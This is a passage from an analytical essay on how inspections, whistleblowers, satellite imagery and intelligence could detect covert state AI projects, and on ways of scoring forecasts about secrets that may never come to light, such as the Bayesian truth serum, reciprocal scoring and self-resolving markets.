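| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Small runs are the hardest to catch because there are fewer clusters to find. The top row is about the size of the run that produced DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so inspectors could miss a model of that class unless they made tens of thousands of visits. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year. The table's figures also depend on inspectors always finding the cluster when they visit the right place. If they overlooked half the clusters, they would need about twice as many visits.

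These results are little help in judging whether a government could hide its own project, because Parshall assumes that investigators can trust the grid's measurements. A state could control the utility, the meters and the inspectors. Foreign inspectors would need their own access to the grid, which a government would be unlikely to grant without an agreement. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

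Better AI methods would make all these limits less useful over time. Suppose a secret project needs 100,000 H100s today. If methods become three times as efficient each year, which Parshall takes as the current rate, the same work will need only 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four. Parshall assumes that a strict agreement would slow improvement to 50% a year, in which case the drop to 10,000 would take nearly six years. Alexander gives this as one reason an agreement can't last indefinitely. Once an ordinary university's computers are enough for a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding the necessary hardware.

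### People who know

A project also needs engineers, electricians, guards and managers, and any of them might talk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, has proposed an agreement that would protect and reward researchers who report secret work. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a training run spread over tens of thousands of small clusters would need technicians to visit each cluster, and that its organisers could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet. The United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious sites.

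The number of people involved depends a lot on how the project is organised. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster needs about one visit a year from a hardware technician, so one or two full-time technicians could look after 130 clusters. Others would have to install the equipment and might wonder what it was for. A large project in a few guarded buildings might employ thousands of people but give most of them little idea of its purpose. A large workforce doesn't guarantee a leak, since Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and kept its secret for about fifteen years.

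There is no good measurement of how often spies or whistleblowers expose projects like this. The critic who gave espionage a 70% chance of success didn't say over what period. If the 70% covers ten years with the same risk each year, the chance of exposure in any one year is about 11%. If it covers one year and the risk stays the same, a project would have less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for three years. Forecasters who agree on 70% could therefore still disagree widely about whether a project would be found in time.

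Plan A is more confident about the later years. It estimates that even with existing methods, other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents at some point. By 2040 in the scenario, everyone is very confident that no such project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and ways of checking AI systems without revealing their owners' secrets. Lie detectors would help a lot if they worked, because inspectors could question the officials who would have to know about a secret project. But people are hardly better than chance at spotting lies, so Plan A relies on lie detectors that would have to be far more accurate than people.

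### Three chances to notice

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends using several methods together, because none is foolproof and each can make up for weaknesses in the others. As an invented example, suppose that in any year satellites have a 20% chance of exposing a covert project, spies 30% and whistleblowers 15%. If the three channels are independent, the chance that they all miss the project in the first year is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 48%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 52%. Over three years, the chance of finding it rises to about 89% (1 − 0.476³).

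The channels probably aren't independent. Tight security around a military base makes it harder to recruit a spy there and harder for an employee to contact a foreign inspector, and satellite images of a guarded base may show nothing unusual. Suppose that 30% of covert projects are in places where none of the three channels works. For each channel's average success rate to stay the same, the yearly chances of success against the other 70% must rise to about 29%, 43% and 21%.

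| Time since the project began | Chance of detection if the channels are independent | Chance if 30% of projects are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52% | 48% |
| 3 years | 89% | 68% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 70% |

The two columns are nearly the same after one year, so an agency could know exactly how well each of its methods works in a typical year and still be badly wrong about the long run. The difference also affects how far a forecaster should lower an estimate when nothing is detected. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability of a covert project and ignores the possibility of false alarms. After ten years without a detection, the estimate would fall below 0.01% if the channels were independent. With the shared blind spot, it would fall only to about 3% and then stay there.

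The same problem affects projects with many sites. If a project has 50 sites and each has an independent 2% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of finding at least one is 64%. But if the sites share a design and a cover story, whatever fools an inspector at one will probably work at the others, and the chance could be much closer to 2%. Parshall's inspection numbers would also be too low if the inspectors' methods had the same weakness at every site in a network.

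Channels can also help each other. A spy who reports a location gives satellite analysts one place to study instead of a whole country, and an odd satellite picture can help an agency decide whom to recruit. This could raise the chance of detection above the figure that assumes the channels are independent. Nobody knows whether this effect or the shared blind spot is stronger for AI projects, but the blind spot matters more to a forecaster interpreting a long period without evidence, because one channel has to find something before it can help another.

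### A government project in the United States

A covert project could also be American. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop whose participants gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would be the first to build an AI that could speed up AI research tenfold. They could draw base rates from a dataset of 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of past AI developments.

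The starting estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of comparison. Someone who compares advanced AI to the Manhattan Project would start near 78%, while someone who compares it to language models would start near 23%. The workshop's 34% is closer to the second figure. With only 35 innovations in five groups, including a few different ones could also change the percentages substantially. The group of forecasters was small too, so 34% is better read as "quite possible but less likely than not" than as a precise estimate.

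The forecast is about who leads the project, and a government can lead one openly. If governments hid the existence of one in five such projects (an invented figure), the probability of a secret American project being first would be about 7%. In the dataset, government-led projects were most often consortia or contracts with private companies, so many people outside government would usually know something. Secrecy is still possible with private companies involved. Union Carbide and DuPont built plants for the Manhattan Project, and most Americans learned of it only when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, although Soviet spies had known for years.

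### The military complex outside Beijing

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's military was building a complex of about 1,500 acres some 30 km south-west of Beijing (summarised in AsiaNews, 2025). American intelligence believes it will be a wartime command centre much larger than the Pentagon. According to El Cronista, satellite pictures show deep holes that military experts expect to hold large bunkers for China's military leaders.

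In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests another possibility, that the complex hides a data-centre campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The site is large, with room to expand, and a nearby lake could provide cooling. Its official purpose would explain the guards and the underground construction. Webster also points out that training works better on one big campus than on distant sites that lose time exchanging data.

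All of this would make the complex a convenient place for such a project, but it is weak evidence that one exists. A command centre would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so the likelihood ratio for those features is close to 1. Based on his preliminary review as a non-specialist, Webster says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there. He adds that a government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal the evidence, which is true but doesn't make it more likely that the project exists.

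The idea was also unlikely to begin with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China has a covert project on a single large campus. If 50 guarded sites are equally likely to hold it, each has a 0.2% chance. If the lake and the room for expansion make this site three times as likely as each of the others, its probability rises only to about 0.6%. American analysts are also watching the complex closely, which would make it harder to hide something else there.

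The Soviet Union once did the reverse, disguising command bunkers near Moscow as research facilities, and American analysts identified them by comparing ten years of pictures. A similar comparison could help reveal a hidden AI site. Heavy power lines, large substations and cooling equipment for hundreds of megawatts would be much better evidence than the size of the site, since a command bunker would have little use for that much electricity.

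## Scoring forecasts about secrets that may never come out

Nobody may ever learn whether the complex outside Beijing hides an AI project, so a forecasting platform can't easily score people on whether it does. Platforms usually ask whether something will come to light by a certain date. If we ignore false reports, the answer depends on two probabilities:

chance of a revelation = chance that the project exists × chance of exposure if it exists

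Suppose the crowd gives a 6% chance that a secret state AI project will come to light by 2028. If an existing project would have a 30% chance of exposure by then, the forecast implies a 20% chance that one exists. Other assumptions about exposure give very different answers.

| Chance of exposure if a project exists | Chance of existence implied by a 6% forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 20% |
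| 60% | 10% |

Someone who reads the 6% as the chance of a secret project will therefore underestimate the risk. Forecasters who disagree completely about whether the project exists can also give the same number, and they will then get the same Brier score whatever happens. Even a "no" in 2028 would be only weak evidence that there is no project. Out of 100 such cases, 94 would produce no revelation, and 14 of those would contain a hidden project, so the estimated chance of a project should fall only from 20% to about 15%.

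### What the rules of real questions reward

Some questions settle as "no" unless evidence appears. Manifold's *Did DeepSeek lie about the GPU compute budget they used* was set to settle as "no" if there was insufficient evidence at the close, and it settled as "no" on 1 January 2026. DeepSeek's figures for V3 were probably honest, but the question would most likely have settled the same way if the company had lied and hidden it well. Another Manifold question, about whether DeepSeek had received unannounced help, was also set to settle as "no" if the answer was unknown.

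Traders on Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025…* bet on whether it would emerge that a major AI company believed it had AGI before October 2023. At one point, the market's 159 traders put the chance at 5%. A "yes" required both that a company had held this belief and that the public found out. The price also depended on what counted as AGI. One trader bet on "yes" because some people thought GPT already qualified.

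The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare…* avoided that problem by counting only an official announcement that a country had achieved AGI. It could therefore resolve "yes" on a false announcement, and it would resolve "no" if a government had AGI but kept it secret.

A contract's deadline can change its price a lot even when the hidden fact stays the same. Solflare's *Will the U.S. confirm that aliens exist?* lists contracts at 5% for a confirmation before July 2026, 18% before 2027 and 36% before 20 January 2029. A later deadline doesn't make aliens more likely to exist, so the differences mostly reflect when officials might make a statement.

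A platform can also cancel a question that it can't settle. Barnett's *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* (2020) drew 90 forecasters on Metaculus, and their median answer was June 2021. Metaculus closed the question as "ambiguous" in May 2022, so it didn't score the forecasts.

Cancelling unresolved questions creates a worse incentive than settling them as "no". If the platform scores only cases in which a project comes to light, the highest-scoring forecast is always 100%. Suppose inspectors could also prove that there was no project in 5% of the cases where none existed. With a 20% chance of existence and a 30% chance of exposure, 100 cases would give 6 proven projects and 4 proven absences, so the highest-scoring forecast would be 60%. Whether the platform cancels unresolved questions or settles them as "no", a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% can expect a better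 score by reporting a different number.

Some question writers avoid the problem. One who wrote a Manifold series on the *AI 2027* scenario refused to ask whether OpenAI had a secret model helping with its research, because nobody could resolve the question accurately.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Other methods can score people even if no one learns the answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews many of them, beginning with the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004.

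Each person answers a question, such as whether the complex hides an AI project, and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The information score then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30% of people answer "yes" and everyone predicted that 20% would, each "yes" answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The predicted share of "no" answers was 80% and the actual share was 70%, so each "no" scores ln(0.875), or about −0.13. A second score penalises inaccurate predictions. If both scores have equal weight, someone who predicted 20% would lose about 0.03, and someone who predicted 30% would lose nothing.

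This encourages honesty because people can treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. An analyst who has noticed large cooling towers at the site will expect other analysts to have noticed them too. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the whole group predicts, and answering "yes" gives her the best expected score if the others are honest. The argument holds only for a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and interpret evidence in the same way.

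A related rule picks the answer that is more popular than predicted, even if most people reject it. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes that the rule, unlike a prediction market, doesn't require the organisers to learn the truth later. It can find a well-informed minority. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasters know that the project exists and expect 10% of the group to say so, while the other 90 expect only 3%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 3.4%, below the actual 10%, so each "yes" answer scores about 1.08.

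*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports some evidence that the truth serum makes people more honest in online surveys, but an honest answer can still be wrong. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes work on political forecasts under the same IARPA programme as the tournament Good Judgment won, where researchers could eventually check the answers.

### Reciprocal scoring

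Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler method, in which organisers recruit forecasters with good records, split them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess at their median should be her best guess at the truth.

A forecaster might also expect the others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they agree. They could win by all answering zero without thinking, all giving a quickly searched figure of 100 million, or all giving a carefully modelled figure of 500 million. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects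 careful work to lead to the same answer.

In June 2021, they tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, prizes were drawn at random. The table gives median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

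| Prize based on | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the truth for central forecasts, and slightly worse for the full range. This is good evidence that it can motivate people to try, but much weaker evidence that it works on questions about secrets, because participants could find relevant public information on all ten questions and nobody was trying to mislead them.

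A second study shows that independent teams can agree closely and still make the same mistake. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths, and their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But in August 2020 their combined median forecast for that year's deaths was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September.

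Private information causes a more serious problem for hidden programmes. A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it, because using it would move her forecast away from that team's median. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But if the evidence is something an employee saw inside a laboratory, and each person has a 0.1% chance of learning it, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 95%, so the employee still has a reason to forecast as if she hadn't seen it.

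### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market gives later forecasters a chance to use what earlier ones knew. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market has a small chance of ending. The final forecast then takes the place of the truth, and most earlier participants receive

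r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the forecast before theirs, q is their own and r is the final one. Someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns about 0.13 if it ends at 30%, and loses about 0.04 if it ends back at 10%.

A participant near the end could exaggerate to influence the final forecast, so the last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else knows that several more people, each with new evidence, will forecast after them and before the final forecast. With a 2% chance of ending after each forecast, the market would average 50 participants. If everyone repeats the first forecast, they earn nothing for doing so because nobody has improved on it, which makes copying less attractive than under reciprocal scoring.

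The proof that honesty is a stable strategy assumes that participants are rational, are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs. Each must have some useful evidence, but none can have evidence that is too strong, and different evidence must lead to different forecasts. Their evidence must also be independent given the true answer. An ordinary market needs a similar condition to guarantee honesty, but it eventually pays traders according to what happened.

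Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on people, and they describe the experimental evidence on related methods as limited and mixed. Lehmann discusses a conventional market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took too long, so the organisers settled the market at its final prices. Its accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay. Lehmann also warns that a conventional market that settles on its own price is a bubble with no underlying value. The random ending and flat fees in Srinivasan and colleagues' market make some forms of manipulation less profitable, but they don't connect the price to the hidden fact.

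### When everyone believes the cover story

All three methods compare forecasters with one another, so a successful deception can make the wrong answer look right. Imagine a state presents a secret AI project as a weather centre. Of 100 forecasters, 95 believe the cover story and give a 3% chance of a secret project, while five doubt it and say 60%. For the truth serum, suppose everyone expected ten of the 100 to doubt the story. For the market, suppose one doubter raises the forecast from 3% to 60%, the next person lowers it again, and it ends at 3%.

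| Method | Says 3% | Says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum information score (higher is better) | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Squared distance from the other team's median (lower is better) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Payment in the self-resolving market (higher is better) | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| Brier score if the project comes to light (lower is better) | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The first three methods give higher scores to the forecasters who were fooled. The truth serum could give the doubters higher scores if they were more common than expected, but that wouldn't show that they were right. In the earlier example, ten people who knew about the project each scored 1.08. They would have scored the same if they had instead read the same forged document.

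Shared evidence can also make a self-resolving market's estimate far too confident. Suppose five participants each have a report that triples the odds that a secret project exists. If the reports are independent, the estimate should rise from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and finally 96%. If all five reports come from one informant like Curveball, it should stop at 25%. But participants who don't know this will still raise it to 96%, and the market will pay them for it.

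A state could also manipulate such a market by trading in it. In an ordinary market it would lose money once the truth came out, but here it would lose money only if later traders corrected the price. On Manifold, traders had undone less than half of Rasooly and Rozzi's false price changes after two months, so a market that ended then might have settled on a price that still included much of the distortion.

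These methods are still useful when forecasters have good public evidence and the main problem is getting them to think carefully about it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend adding reciprocal scoring to ordinary accuracy scores, which is safer than relying on it alone. For hidden programmes, a high reciprocal score is good evidence that a forecaster understands what other forecasters think, but only weak evidence that she has detected a deception.

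### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecasts and score them when governments open their files. Researchers scored American nuclear estimates from 1957 to 1966 more than half a century later. On Metaculus, 60 forecasters have estimated how many hours the first AGI will have been online before it becomes publicly known, according to historians 50 years afterwards. Their median was about 1,210 hours, or 50 days. But few people will work harder today for a score they may not live to see, and governments may never release the most interesting files. An agency could also test forecasters on its own secret facilities, where it already knows the answers, though skill at finding those may not carry over to finding a rival's.

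Questions about observable traces give results much sooner. A platform could ask whether satellite pictures will show a large new substation at a suspicious site by 2028. Suppose forecasters give this a 50% chance if the site holds an AI project and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A crowd forecast of 18% for the substation then implies a 20% chance of a project. But if the chance without a project is 15%, the same forecast implies only about 9%. The platform can score the substation forecast, but inferring a project from it remains a matter of judgment. The state can also hide the substation or build others as decoys.

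Traces can also stop being informative for ordinary reasons. Traders in a Manifold market on whether OpenAI thought it had built AGI used the company's agreement with Microsoft as a stand-in, because excluding a technology from the agreement might hint that OpenAI considered it AGI. One participant objected that an exclusion was "most definitely not proof" of that. The companies then changed the agreement, and another trader complained that everyone was now betting on how a moderator would interpret the question.

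Forecasters with separate sources are harder to fool all at once. If one panel saw only satellite pictures and another only trade records, a false sign on a building could mislead the first without affecting the second, so a large disagreement between them would be worth investigating. Paying each panel to match the other would give both a reason to ignore evidence they thought the other lacked. It would be better to pay them for accuracy on traces they can check.

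Srinivasan and colleagues consider a version with two separate markets, each scored against the other. They prefer a single market because each of two prices would reflect only half the information. Keeping the markets apart could be worth that loss when a state is spreading false evidence, as long as the state hasn't planted the same story in both sets of sources.
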